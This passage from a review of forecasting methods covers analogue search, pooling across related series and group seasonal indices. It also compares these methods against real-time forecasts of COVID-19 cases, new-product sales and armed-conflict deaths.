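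The single regression fitted to all series at once did best on tourism, where the records averaged 299 months. Its scaled error over the full horizon was 1.33, compared with 1.85 for exponential smoothing. On the fridges, the shortest series of all, it was less accurate than exponential smoothing. The short-series claim would suggest the opposite pattern. The difference is probably due to the total amount of data, since the fridges have about 1,400 observations in all and the tourism series have over 100,000. On the 72 CIF series, the regression failed outright, with an average scaled error above 100,000, probably because it used raw values from series of vastly different magnitudes.

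### Older and newer comparisons

Before cross-series matching, researchers had mostly looked for nearest neighbours within each M3 series. *An Empirical Comparison of Machine Learning Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Ahmed, Atiya and colleagues, 2010) compared machine-learning models on about a thousand of the monthly series. *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) later used 1,045 of the monthly series to compare eight machine-learning methods, including nearest-neighbour regression, with eight traditional ones. The traditional methods were more accurate at every horizon and on both error measures, and they needed much less computation.

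Those results are little evidence of how well a large library could work, because a nearest-neighbour search within a monthly M3 series has only about a hundred overlapping segments to compare. They are also outdated as evidence about machine learning, which has done better in the later M competitions, as the review *Selected Topics in Time Series Forecasting* notes.

Recent work has extended the idea of looking up past cases more than it has retested the original method. *Nearest Neighbor Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2025) looks up similar past situations in a trained model's training data and blends what followed them with the model's forecast. Like the average with exponential smoothing, this method uses analogues to supplement a model.

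*MetaARIMA* (2026) comes closest to repeating the competition experiment. It uses M4 to learn how to configure ARIMA models, with a separate learner for each frequency, and then applies the result without retraining to the M1, M3 and tourism data. Its targets include 617 monthly series from M1 and 1,428 from M3, the same total of 2,045 as in Kang and colleagues' experiment. It uses the M4 series only to choose model settings, and an ARIMA model still produces the forecast. Running both methods on those targets, with the same dates and the same shortened histories, would show whether forecasts of a short series improve more from using other series' continuations or from using model settings learned from other series.

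## Studies of related products and regions

For each competition series, Kang and colleagues searched a library that mixed every kind of data. A company or public body usually knows more about how its own series are related. A retailer knows that kettles and toasters are both kitchen appliances, and a county knows that its school districts depend on the same local economy. Several studies have used such groups, but most share a trend, a seasonal pattern or a set of model weights across the group instead of copying what followed similar patterns in other series.

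### Tax revenue in 40 school districts

*Bayesian Forecasting for Seemingly Unrelated Time Series* (Duncan, Gorr and Szczypula, 1993) forecasts income tax revenue for 40 school districts in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from 15 years of data. It compares two versions of a Kalman filter, which updates its estimates of a series' level and trend each time a new value arrives. One version treats each district separately, while the other uses Bayesian pooling, which combines each district's estimates with estimates for the whole group.

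As in the simple model of product averages, the more reliable estimate gets more weight. But the balance shifts much faster for a trend than for an average. Suppose that monthly noise has a standard deviation of 10 units, that growth rates within a group have a standard deviation of 1 unit a month, and that the forecaster knows the group's average growth precisely. A straight line fitted to n months of the target's sales estimates its growth with an error variance of

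12 × 10² / (n(n² − 1))

and the best weight for this estimate is 1/(1 + error variance). The group's growth rate gets the rest.

| Months of target history (n) | Error variance of own trend | Weight on own trend | Weight on own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.71 | 15% | 49% |
| 12 | 0.70 | 59% | 66% |
| 24 | 0.09 | 92% | 79% |

The last column uses the earlier example, in which product averages had a standard deviation of 4 units. After six months, the forecaster should take most of the trend from the group. After two years, the target's own trend is nearly enough, but some pooling still improves the estimate of its average.

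The pooled version was more accurate for the school districts. Its advantage was larger with shorter histories, at longer forecast horizons, and for districts more sensitive to the economic cycle. The result for shorter histories supports the claim about short targets more directly than the competition data did.

Shared shocks make pooling less useful, as noted earlier, but the last result probably reflects how early pooling can detect them. Forty districts provide 40 readings of the economy in the same year, so pooling can detect a downturn sooner than one district's record can. An analogue search can't use those readings in the same way, because a downturn that has just begun has no complete continuation to copy.

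### Employment, industrial production and prices

*Forecasting Related Time Series* (2026), by the economists Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson, describes a modern version of Bayesian pooling. It calls series related if they follow similar processes, are statistically dependent, or both. If the series for different US states depend on their own past values in similar ways, a forecaster can borrow model weights from one state for another. If the series also move together, recent news from one state may help forecast another.

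In an earlier presentation of the work, Müller and Watson (2025) start by regressing each series separately on its previous 12 months, then add features one at a time. The table shows the typical size of the errors (root mean squared error) in forecasts of average growth over the next one, three and six months, divided by that of the separate regressions, so values below 1 are improvements.

| | Employment, 50 US states | Industrial production, 16 European countries | Inflation, 17 US consumption sectors |
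|---|---|---|---|
| Weights pulled towards zero | 0.97, 0.99, 1.02 | 0.98, 0.99, 0.98 | 0.96, 0.96, 0.97 |
| Weights pulled towards shared values | 0.95, 0.94, 0.96 | 0.98, 0.99, 0.98 | 0.96, 0.98, 1.01 |
| Full model, including a common factor | 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.96, 0.98 | 0.95, 0.96, 0.96 |

The method in the first row reduces overfitting by making the weights smaller but uses no information from other series, so the difference between the first two rows is the effect of borrowing that information. Borrowing reduced the error for the states by a further 2% to 6%, made no difference for the European countries, and made the longer inflation forecasts worse.

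This pattern fits the claim about homogeneous groups, since the states share a currency, a central government and a way of counting jobs, while the consumption sectors include both food and energy. But three datasets are too few to establish the claim. They also provide little evidence about short series, because even the first employment forecast used almost ten years of monthly data.

Using information from other states improved the forecast range more than the central forecast. Müller and Watson also forecast the level that a state's employment growth should fall below only 5% of the time. For forecasts six months ahead, using information from other states reduced the relative loss from 1.08 to 0.89. In later slides, they conclude that shared weights and common factors improve central forecasts, while allowing for outliers and changing volatility mainly improves the ranges.

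A forecaster can also pool data from neighbouring series without defining a group. *Comparative Analyses* (2008), a book chapter on mortality forecasting, uses similarities between adjacent age groups and between nearby areas. According to the chapter, forecasts should improve most when the series are short, sparse or noisy and the forecaster knows how they are related.

### Borrowing a seasonal pattern

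Seasonal patterns are good candidates for borrowing from related products. Christmas affects many products at once, but two years of sales for one product include only two Christmases. The forecaster can estimate one seasonal profile for the group and apply it to every product, while each keeps its own level and trend.

The profile usually consists of an index for each month, where 1.5 means sales are 50% above average. Suppose the indices for kitchen appliances are 1.0 in October, 1.1 in November, 1.5 in December and 0.8 in January. The kettle sold 140 units in October, so assuming no trend, the buyer would forecast 154, 210 and 112 for the next three months.

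There are two common ways to calculate the indices. Dalhart's method (1974) estimates a profile for each product and averages the profiles. Withycombe's method (1989) adds up all the products' sales and estimates one profile from the total, so the best-selling products have the most influence.

Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, review several tests:

- Withycombe used 29 products from three companies. Group indices lowered the mean squared error in all six product lines, by 2% to 21%, but they were more accurate in only 56% of 289 individual forecasts.
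- Bunn and Vassilopoulos used 44 sales series from a British department store chain. Indices from the same class of business cut the absolute error by 8% to 25%, depending on the model.
- Gorr, Olligschlaeger and Thompson combined seasonal crime patterns from six police precincts in Pittsburgh, which reduced the error by about 8%.

#### When to use the group's profile

Even if every product has the same seasonal pattern, a product with steady sales may be better off with its own estimate. Chen and Boylan (2006), in *Use of individual and group seasonal indices in subaggregate demand forecasting*, derived rules for choosing. For a seasonal pattern that adds or subtracts a fixed number of units, the forecaster should use the group's profile if

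σ² > V, where V = (variance of the noise in the group's total sales) / m²

Here σ² is the variance of the product's own noise, m is the number of products, and V is the noise variance of the group's average sales. Grouping a noisy product with steadier ones improves its forecast, but grouping can make the forecast for a very steady product worse.

The rule needs an extra term if the product's pattern differs from the group's. The error formulas in Boylan, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Formation of Seasonal Groups and Application of Seasonal Indices*, imply that with y full years of monthly data, the group's profile is better if

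(11/12) × (σ² − V) / y > d²

where d² is the average squared gap between the product's true seasonal effects and the group's.

For example, if 20 products have monthly noise with a standard deviation of 10 units, and the noise is unrelated across products, then σ² is 100 and V is 5. If the product's seasonal effects typically differ from the group's by 5 units, the group's profile is better for up to about 3.5 years of data. If they typically differ by 3 units, it is better for almost ten years.

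#### A test on lighting products

Boylan and colleagues tested group profiles on five years of monthly sales for 218 lighting products. They estimated the profiles from the first four years and forecast the fifth. The company had already sorted its products into seven groups, such as incandescent bulbs and compact fluorescents. Boylan and colleagues compared these with seven groups from K-means clustering, which groups products with similar seasonal profiles, and seven from another clustering method. The second method put 209 of the products into one group.

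The table shows the average error as SMAPE, in percent.

| Source of the seasonal profile | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each product's own history | 50.43 | 51.67 | 54.07 | 54.66 |
| The company's groups | 49.29 | 51.21 | 55.44 | 56.70 |
| K-means groups | 48.98 | 50.85 | 54.83 | 56.19 |
| One group of 209 products, six tiny groups | 49.15 | 51.17 | 55.72 | 57.39 |

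Group profiles improved forecasts slightly at short horizons and worsened them at long ones. They look better on squared error averaged to reflect the typical product. The company's groups cut this error by 19% one month ahead and 4% nine months ahead.

Using the company's knowledge of its products to group them improved the forecasts very little. For forecasts one month ahead, the company's seven groups did no better than a single group containing nearly all the products. All 218 products are for lighting, so those in the large group were already related, but dividing it further by type of lamp made little difference.

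Boylan and colleagues got much better results by using the group's profile for some products and the product's own profile for others. With K-means groups, this lowered the error of forecasts made nine months ahead to 51.84. However, they seem to have made the choice by comparing errors in the test year, which a forecaster can't do in advance. The improvement is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a company should expect.

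A simpler way to improve a noisy seasonal profile is to shrink its effects. If a product's December sales look 50% above average after two years, the forecaster might assume 40%. Armstrong, Green and Graefe calculate that shrinking reduced the error by 3.1% on average on the same lighting data, with two to four years of history. This is about the same reduction as group profiles achieved one month ahead in the later test, and shrinking requires no data from other products.

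Chen and Boylan compared pooling with shrinking in *Empirical evidence on individual, group and shrinkage seasonal indices*. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report in *Generalised Estimators for Seasonal Forecasting by Combining Grouping with Shrinkage Approaches* that both improved on individual profiles, especially when the history was short and noisy. A study that compares pooling only with an unadjusted individual profile may therefore attribute to other products' data a gain that shrinking could have provided. Shrinking can't help the kettle's winter forecast, though, because the kettle has no winter sales from which to make an estimate to shrink.

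Forecasters can build the shared profile into exponential smoothing instead of calculating it separately. Dekker and colleagues did this in 2004 for two wholesalers, using a shared seasonal pattern but a separate level and trend for each product. Their method outperformed standard exponential smoothing. *Cross-learning with short seasonal time series* (Chen, Boylan and Svetunkov, 2023) extends the usual classification of exponential smoothing models to help forecasters learn from similar series with very short histories.

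#### Similar products or the group total?

In *Forecasting Short Seasonal Time Series Using Aggregate and Analogous Series*, Leonard (2007) recommends forecasting short seasonal series with the help of the histories of analogous products and the total for a group that includes the product. He provides a selection tree to help forecasters choose a modelling approach.

A total is usually less noisy, and it continues even as individual products are added or discontinued. But its trend can be misleading. If a retailer doubles its range of kitchen appliances, total sales may rise while sales of each appliance fall. Similar products are better for estimating a trend, provided there are enough of them to average out the noise. The buyer forecasting the kettle's sales could reasonably take the seasonal pattern from all kitchen appliances and the trend from earlier kettles.

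### New products

The kettle is also a new product, so its sales may have grown from March to October because customers were discovering it. An ordinary library may contain few examples of such growth. The buyer's 300 histories each cover five full years, and many of those products probably launched before the records began. Products that failed within five years are missing. A matched segment might show sales of an established toaster recovering from a poor summer, which is little help in forecasting a kettle's first year.

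For a new product, the forecaster should therefore line up past products by time since launch. This makes the library much smaller, because each product launches only once and supplies one segment instead of 54.

#### Whole life cycles at Dell

In *Forecasting new product life cycle curves*, Hu, Acimovic and colleagues forecast orders for ready-to-launch products that resembled earlier ones. They fitted a curve to each earlier product's orders, grouped the curves of similar products and used a representative curve from the new product's group as the forecast. The curves included triangles and trapezoids, which rise to a peak or plateau and then decline. They also tried the more elaborate Bass model, in which some customers buy independently and others imitate earlier buyers.

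Acimovic, Hu and colleagues describe the dataset, which contains 8,935 weekly observations of 170 Dell computer products sold in North America between 2013 and 2016. In the 2017 version of the study, Hu and colleagues found that triangles and trapezoids worked best when an algorithm chose the groups from the data, and that groups based on known product characteristics did less well. The best method's average absolute error was about 3–4% lower than that of Dell's forecasts.

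This is a small gain, but Dell's forecasts are a more demanding benchmark than a simple statistical model because the company could use whatever it knew about its products. The online appendix shows larger gains for two example products, with Hu and colleagues' forecasts having a MASE 8% to 24% lower than Dell's in six comparisons. These examples make the method look better than it did on average.

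Product characteristics can still help before launch, when a product has no sales to compare with past curves and the forecaster needs other information to decide which group it belongs to. *A Machine Learning-based Framework for Forecasting Sales of New Products* (Elalem, Meier and Seifert, 2022) includes two quantitative methods for assigning a new product with few sales of its own to a group of earlier products.

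#### Updating after the first weeks

Life-cycle curves describe the shape of demand but not its scale, so two computers with the same curve can sell in very different quantities. Forecasters can estimate the scale from early sales. Wright and Stern (2015), in *Forecasting new product trial with analogous series*, used early sales to forecast how many consumers would try a brand during its first year.

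Their method multiplies the number of people who tried a new brand in its first 13 weeks by a factor from earlier launches in other markets. Suppose earlier brands had, on average, 2.2 times as many triers after a year as after 13 weeks. If 50,000 people have tried the new brand by week 13, the forecast is 110,000 after a year.

Armstrong, Green and Graefe report that this reduced the average percentage error by 43% compared with the exponential-gamma, a standard marketing model calibrated on the same 13 weeks. This is the largest advantage in any of these studies over a model that uses only the target series. The target series was very short, and the forecast horizon was three times as long as the history.

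The method is close to an analogue forecast. It scales earlier series by their value at week 13 and averages what followed, but it does not search for similar patterns or require information about the product category or marketing campaign. Like the competition results with hundreds of analogues, this suggests that using the typical path of many series can be more useful than searching carefully for the most similar ones.

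The number of people who have ever tried a brand is easier to forecast than monthly sales, because it can only rise and its growth usually slows. Sales also depend on repeat purchases, which can fall. A buyer who applied one multiplier to the kettle's sales would also fail to account for Christmas, unless the earlier kettles had launched in March too.

Attributes can suggest a product's life-cycle curve and seasonal pattern before the first sale. After a few weeks, sales data show what the product's sales volume is likely to be, but they may take much longer to show which curve it is following, since a product that will fade after a year and one that will last for five can start the same way. The buyer should therefore keep using the attributes after sales data arrive, then rely on them less as the record grows.

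### Products that often sell nothing

Many products, especially spare parts, have months with no sales, a pattern forecasters call intermittent demand. Goldsmith and Sachs (2025) show that demand for some of a car manufacturer's parts rises, peaks and declines over several years, with no demand in some months. Data on older parts could help forecast when demand for a newer one will decline, but zeros cause problems at almost every step of an analogue forecast.

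If a part sells in 30% of months, chosen at random, dividing a segment by its last value fails 70% of the time because that value is zero. Dividing by the segment's average still fails when every month has no sales, which happens for 24% of four-month segments. For a part that sells in only 10% of months, it happens for 66% of them.

These empty segments also match each other perfectly, whatever the part or its usual order size. The distance calculation then can't choose among them.

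The median makes things worse. If at least 70% of the continuations are zero in any given month, their median is zero, so it forecasts no further sales of the part. The mean gives about 1.2 units, which is far more useful for ordering stock. Yet the zero forecast would score better on MASE, because its average absolute error is 1.2, compared with 1.68 for a constant forecast of 1.2.

Armstrong (2001), in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, notes that zeros are a particular problem for multiplicative methods. He suggests combining similar items or combining months into quarters, which reduces the share of empty periods in this example from 70% to 34%. He also suggests Croston's method, which applies exponential smoothing separately to the size of orders and the time between them. Here it would estimate orders of four units about every 3.3 months, or 1.2 units a month.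 One study that Armstrong cites found the method substantially more accurate than ordinary exponential smoothing.

It would probably also be better to borrow Croston's two quantities, the size of orders and the time between them, from other parts than to borrow a sequence of mostly empty months. A single order gives almost no information about how often a new part will be ordered, but the order histories of 50 similar parts might.

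### When a product group misleads

Sales records show what a shop sold, which may differ from what customers wanted. Suppose a supplier's delay left most kettles out of stock last December. The group's profile then has no Christmas peak, so the buyer orders too few kettles and runs out again. Armstrong recommends removing the effects of stock-outs and price cuts before forecasting. A retailer using a library of series has to do this for every product in it, including the continuations.

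A single promotion can distort the seasonal index for a whole group of products if the forecaster calculates it from total sales. For example, 20 products might together sell 10,000 units a month, half of them from one best-seller. A promotion every November raises the best-seller's sales by 50% and leaves the others unchanged. Withycombe's method gives the whole group a November index of 1.22, so the buyer would order 22% too much of the other 19 products. Dalhart's method gives 1.02, because it counts the best-seller as only one product in 20. One-off bulk orders can distort the index in a similar way, and Acimovic and colleagues warn that Dell's data seem to include some.

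Products can also be in the wrong category. A travel kettle may sell best before the summer holidays, even though the retailer lists it with kitchen appliances. If its seasonal effects typically differ from the group's by 20 units, then in the earlier example its own profile is better than the group's after only one full year. Even a correct category may not be enough, as with the smart fridges from one business.

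Shared shocks also shorten the time for which a group's profile is useful. In the example with 20 products and a typical seasonal gap of 5 units, the limit was about 3.5 years when each product's noise was independent. If the noise in every two products has a correlation of 0.5, V rises from 5 to 52.5 and the limit drops to about 1.7 years. Records of discontinued products can help because they cover other Christmases.

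## Comparisons with operational forecasts of epidemics and armed conflict

In most of the tests so far, researchers chose the competing models themselves and ran them after the outcomes were known. Dell's forecasts were an exception, because the company had made them before it knew its sales. Researchers have also compared analogue methods with forecasts of epidemics and armed conflict that were made in advance. During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of teams sent forecasts to a public archive, and a system called VIEWS publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict.

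### What a real-time rival adds

A forecaster working in real time sees only provisional figures. Suppose a state recorded 1,000 cases last week and has counted 900 so far this week, but late reports eventually raise this week's figure to 1,200. On the day of the forecast, cases seem to have fallen by 100, although they rose by 200 in the final data. An analogue search would match the provisional figures to shrinking outbreaks and the final figures to growing ones. A researcher who tests a method on final data therefore gives it an advantage over forecasts that teams issued at the time.

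The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, an archive started at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in March 2020, reduces this problem. From mid-August 2020 it recorded the data as they looked on each date, so researchers can later run a new method on the same figures the competing teams had.

Even when a method uses only the data available at the time of each forecast, the researcher testing it knows how the pandemic went. They can try ten versions of the method and publish the best one, and they can choose the test period, the horizon and the error measure. The teams had to submit their forecasts before the outcome was known.

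### Libraries of real epidemics

According to Murph and colleagues, the method of analogues was more accurate than linear autoregressive models, which are related to ARIMA, in Viboud and colleagues' test on French influenza. It did especially well when the flu seasons didn't recur at precise intervals, probably because an analogue search can match the start of an early season with the start of a late one. But the researchers again ran the competing models themselves, and the 18-year record was long. The method gave no prediction intervals.

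No country had a long history of COVID-19 in 2020, so in *Learning from the past*, Morel and colleagues (2023) pooled case curves from 61 regions. They first removed noise and seasonality from each curve to make the regions comparable. The larger library of curves improved the forecasts, and the median of the continuations did slightly better than a weighted average.

Pooling data from 61 regions helps less in a new epidemic than one might expect, because all the records start at about the same time and so are about as short as the target series. Morel and colleagues began forecasting only after 150 days of data. By then the regions supplied many segments, but none included a second winter.

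### A library of simulated epidemics

Murph and colleagues avoid the wait by simulating the library. They start from the SIR model, which divides a population into the shares who are susceptible (S), infectious (I) and recovered (R):

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the rate of transmission and γ the rate of recovery. If β is 1.5 a week and γ is 1, each infected person initially infects about 1.5 others, and infections grow. Infections start to fall once fewer than two-thirds of the population are still susceptible, because βS is then smaller than γ. Each run of the model therefore produces a single wave.

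To build the library, Murph and colleagues ran the model with many rates, so that the number of people each case initially infects ranged from about 1.1 to 19.2. This covers diseases from influenza to Zika. They joined several waves together at random intervals, scaled them to a wide range of sizes and added noise. The method assumes only that a few weeks of the real epidemic will resemble a few weeks of some simulated one, so the real epidemic doesn't have to follow the SIR model from start to finish.

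They chose the settings on a separate set of simulated outbreaks, since there is no data on a new disease to use for tuning. They tried a range of settings and fitted a curve that predicts the error from the settings. Then, for five rounds, they tested the most promising combination and refitted the curve. The resulting settings were a library of N = 18,387 segments, a segment length L of five weeks, and k = 4,422 analogues. The forecast is the median of the analogues' continuations.

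The distance between two series is the sum of the absolute differences between their week-to-week changes. Five weekly values give four changes. Murph and colleagues use changes because the simulated outbreaks differ so much in scale, but subtracting one week's value from the next removes only the level of a series. An outbreak that grew from 1,000 to 1,050 cases has the same change as one that grew from 100 to 150, though the second grew ten times as fast in percentage terms.

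The forecast also uses surprisingly many analogues, 4,422 segments or 24% of the library. Murph and colleagues argue that a broad library does no harm because segments unlike the target won't be among the closest matches. That argument is weaker when the closest matches include nearly a quarter of the library. As with Kang and colleagues' 500 analogues, the forecast probably resembles the typical path of a broad class of outbreaks more than the path of a few very similar ones.

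#### Intervals from past errors

Murph and colleagues base the width of their prediction intervals on the method's recent errors. They deliberately made the library as varied as possible, so the spread of the continuations partly reflects their choices about what to simulate and can't serve as a prediction interval.

They assume that the number of cases follows a negative binomial distribution, which suits counts that vary a lot. Its mean μ is the forecast, and its variance is

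μ + μ²/r

where a smaller r means more uncertainty. For a forecast of 1,000 cases, the standard deviation is about 318 if r = 10 and 708 if r = 2. They estimate r separately for each horizon, using the value that makes the recent errors most likely.

Estimating r from forecast errors requires about 11 weeks of data. The first match uses the first five weeks, which leaves six errors for forecasts one week ahead and three for forecasts four weeks ahead. With so few errors, the estimates of r were often near zero, so Murph and colleagues require r to be greater than 1. Before week 11, the forecaster has to choose r by judgment or from simulations. The method therefore needs some history of the disease for its intervals, though not for its central forecast.

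Over the whole test, the intervals contained roughly the intended share of outcomes, though they were slightly too wide at levels up to 70% and slightly too narrow from 80% upwards. Some early intervals were very wide. In late July 2020, the four-week-ahead interval for California extended above 350,000 weekly cases. An interval that wide would have been hard for a health department to use, although the state later reported 852,280 cases in one week during the Omicron wave.

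#### Results against the Forecast Hub

Murph and colleagues forecast weekly cases in the US states one to four weeks ahead, from August 2020 to March 2023. They compared their method with each Hub model only on the dates, states and horizons that model had forecast. Their method had a lower average absolute error than about 78% of the 57 models.

For 54 of the models they could also compare the weighted interval score, which combines the error of the median with the interval scores for 50%, 80% and 95% intervals:

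(0.5 × absolute error + 0.25 × score for 50% + 0.1 × score for 80% + 0.025 × score for 95%) / 3.5

On this score, the method beat about 76% of the models. All 23,068 forecasts took about 15 minutes on 50 processors.

A method could outperform most of the Hub models without being much better than a baseline that repeats the latest weekly count. Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026) report in *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting* that only seven of 22 real-time models beat that baseline. Murph and colleagues also compared their method with a stronger group, the ten models whose interval scores had been comparable to the baseline's or better. Their method beat at least half of these for every test end date after October 2020.

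Murph and colleagues' method did worse in the first weeks of the test because it failed to forecast a dip in cases just before October 2020. Those weeks are a small part of the test, but they are important because the method was designed for new epidemics. Its forecasts from the spring and summer rely on figures that health departments had since corrected. By mid-August, the US also had about as much data as Morel and colleagues needed for a library of real curves. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a simulated library is better than a real one at the start of an epidemic.

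The average absolute error is also measured in cases, so large states and large waves contribute most to it. A method that forecast well in California during Omicron could forecast poorly in Vermont for months with little effect on its average.

Murph and colleagues acknowledge that they knew the method's accuracy on real data throughout development, although they never trained it on those data. They also had far more time than the teams working during the pandemic, and they don't claim their method is better than any Hub model.

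Murph, Beesley and colleagues (2026) tested the simulated-library method on more diseases in *A disease-agnostic approach to ensemble learning for infectious disease forecasting*. They forecast 11 sets of outbreak data, including measles, polio, smallpox and dengue, using nine simple models, two of which were versions of the method. An equal-weight average of eight of the models had an average rank of 3.27 among 11 competitors, better than any single model. A weighting scheme trained on simulated outbreaks to adjust each model's weight to the situation had an average rank of 1.45, and its absolute error averaged 12% less than that of equal weights. For California in late August 2020, it gave most weight to the two analogue versions and a long-run average, which turned out to be the closest. As in the competition data, analogues were more useful as part of a combination than alone.

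### Does the library have to be real?

Osthus and colleagues trained neural networks to forecast COVID-19 using either simulations or health agencies' long records of influenza, mumps, tuberculosis and other respiratory diseases. The records would seem the more natural choice. The networks don't look up analogues, but like methods that do, they rely on other outbreaks to learn how the last 20 weeks of a series lead to the next four.

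The training set contained no COVID-19 data. The simulated outbreaks came from a program that models individual people and an evolving virus, so the program can produce new variants and repeated waves. Each simulated series had 20 versions, altered to imitate real reporting with changes such as faster time scales, random noise and occasional extreme values.

The test covered US states from June 2020 to December 2022. For part of that period, Osthus and colleagues could also compare their scores with those of the Hub's ensemble, which combines the teams' forecasts.

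| Training data | Series | Training examples (millions) | Better interval score than the Hub ensemble? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real outbreaks of other respiratory diseases | 2,167 | 2.1 | No |
| Simulated total cases | 36,600 | 8.6 | Yes, when forecasting total cases |
| Simulated cases of each variant | 36,570 | 9.8 | Yes, when forecasting each variant |
| All three | 75,337 | 20.6 | Yes |

Over the full period, every version had absolute errors 7% to 22% lower than the baseline's. Simulated data gave better forecasts than real data, and a mixture of the two gave the best forecasts.

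Osthus and colleagues checked whether the simulated data did better only because there was more of it. They retrained the networks on equal amounts of each kind, from 2,500 examples to 10 million. At equal size, the simulated data still generally did better than the real data, and the mixture generally did better than both. Accuracy improved up to about a million examples and then levelled off. This suggests that adding more of the same outbreaks eventually stops helping, though an analogue search may level off at a very different size.

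The better explanation is that the simulated outbreaks looked more like COVID-19. Osthus and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real 20-week segments of other diseases from simulated ones, then gave it segments of COVID-19. It misclassified over 90% of them as simulated, so the real library, although it consisted entirely of respiratory diseases, contained few segments that resembled those of COVID-19.

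This bears on the claim about homogeneous libraries, because the series weren't alike despite sharing a category, just as the smart fridges weren't alike despite sharing a business. A forecaster choosing between two libraries could first run the same kind of check on the target's recent segments, though it would compare only past segments, not what follows them.

Hindsight may explain part of the resemblance. Osthus and colleagues developed their simulations after the pandemic and acknowledge that what they knew about COVID-19 may have influenced the simulations. They also used case counts as they stood in September 2023, while the Hub ensemble had only provisional ones. Their scores against the ensemble are therefore best cases. The comparison between training sets is less affected because every network had the same corrected inputs.

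Forecasting each variant separately and adding up the results also improved accuracy, mainly when a wave was about to fall or already falling. At the Omicron peak in New Mexico, networks given only total cases predicted a flat or slightly falling curve, while those given data on each variant correctly predicted a steep drop. An analogue search might benefit too, since a total of several overlapping waves is harder to match than a single wave. However, the genetic data arrived too late to forecast the variants separately in real time.

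### Matching the course of a war

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) forecasts deaths in state-based armed conflict, in which at least one side is a government. It combines many models and sometimes uses hundreds of variables, including economic and political ones. It forecasts up to three years ahead.

Analogue methods use only the record of past deaths, which limits them less than one might expect. *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), describes a VIEWS forecasting contest in which models based on where and when violence had recently occurred did particularly well, even when very simple.

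*A shape-based approach to conflict forecasting* (Chadefaux, 2021) introduced an analogue method for that contest and reported a lower mean squared error than the benchmark's. The method compared a country's recent deaths with every past sequence in the library and averaged what followed each one, giving closer matches more weight. Thousands of poor matches with small weights can together still outweigh a few good ones, so the forecasts were mostly flat.

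Schincariol (2026), in *The Geometry of Instability*, presents a successor called ShapeFinder, whose country-level version he developed with Hannah Frank and Chadefaux. It works as follows:

1. Take the country's last ten months of deaths.
2. Search all countries' records since 1989 for segments of 8 to 12 months with a similar shape, after rescaling each segment to run from 0 to 1.
3. Measure the distance with DTW, and relax the threshold until at least five segments qualify.
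4. Sort the 12-month continuations into groups that resemble each other.
5. Forecast the average of the largest group.

The groups are meant to represent distinct scenarios. Suppose a country has had 100 deaths a month. In five of its eight analogues, deaths fell to 20, and in the other three they rose to 200. The average of the eight outcomes is 87.5, which matches none of them. ShapeFinder forecasts 20 and can assign this scenario a probability of about 63%.

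This is easier to interpret, but it raises the expected squared error. If the probabilities are right, the expected squared error is about 7,600 for a forecast of 87.5 and about 12,150 for a forecast of 20. An aid agency may also care most about the smaller group, which the single forecast leaves out.

#### The test on whole countries

Schincariol's team forecast each month of 2022 and 2023, using data up to the end of the previous year. The VIEWS forecasts were issued before the events, while ShapeFinder's were made retrospectively from data downloaded in April 2024, so they may have benefited from later corrections to that data.

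VIEWS had the lower mean squared error, but this measure hardly separates good forecasts from trivial ones. Most countries have no conflict deaths in most months, and VIEWS did not do significantly better than a forecast of zero deaths everywhere.

The team therefore added a measure of how well a forecast captures changes from month to month. Each month's score is

exp(−5 × |predicted change − actual change| / |actual change|)

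and higher is better. If deaths rise by 100, a forecast of +80 scores 0.37 and a flat forecast scores less than 0.01. A forecast that gets the change right but is a month early or late scores half as much as a perfect one.

ShapeFinder did better than VIEWS on this measure. The team designed the measure to reward risky forecasts, and they chose the factor of 5 after an experiment with an invented series in which it favoured such a forecast. The measure can also penalise errors in timing surprisingly little. A rise of exactly the right size in the wrong month scores 0.5, while a rise in the right month that is 20% too small scores only 0.37. Still, the main results held when the team changed the factor or used DTW to compare the forecast with the outcome.

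A combination of ShapeFinder and VIEWS did better than either method alone on both measures. It used ShapeFinder when a pattern had occurred more than three times before and at least half of its continuations fell in the largest group, unless recent violence was very severe. It used VIEWS for the rest, about a third of cases. The results of the analogue search therefore give some indication of when to trust its forecasts, although the team found that the groups' probabilities were only roughly accurate.

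ShapeFinder did best in countries with sustained fighting and several rises and falls, such as Afghanistan, Colombia, India and the Philippines. It did worst where a single spike interrupted months without deaths, as in Spain, Djibouti and the United Kingdom. Rescaling probably contributed to the poor results in those countries. If a country has one attack that kills 50 people, and its analogue had one death followed by three, the rescaled forecast is 150 deaths, even though the analogue's rise from one to three may have been due to chance.

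The team also replaced the matched segments with random ones from the library, a test missing from Kang and colleagues' study. Accuracy fell notably, especially when measured by squared error, so the matching was useful. Forecasts were also much less accurate when the team used only the closest one, three or five matches. Both results fit the competition data, where many moderately close matches were a good guide but a single close match was not.

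#### The test on a map

Country totals are too coarse for someone deciding where to send aid. *The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) adapts ShapeFinder to a grid of cells about 55 kilometres wide, covering Africa and the Middle East. At this scale, only 0.2% of the observations record any deaths.

The method first finds active zones, which are groups of nearby cells that had deaths in the past 12 months. Each zone's record is a three-dimensional pattern, with two dimensions for the map and one for time. Schincariol rescales it to a cube and compares it with past patterns using the earth mover's distance, which treats each pattern as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one pile into the other. For example, if a fifth of the deaths have to move half the width of the cube, the distance is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

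Two patterns match only if the distance between them is below 0.15 and their numbers of cell-months with deaths agree to within about 5%. The search also rotates each pattern to four orientations, so fighting that spread north can match fighting that spread east. As before, the forecast is the average of the largest group of continuations.

Schincariol tested whether similar patterns led to similar outcomes. In general, the more similar two past patterns were, the more similar their continuations were, both in shape and in how much violence increased. Analogue forecasting depends on this assumption, and few of the other studies test it as directly.

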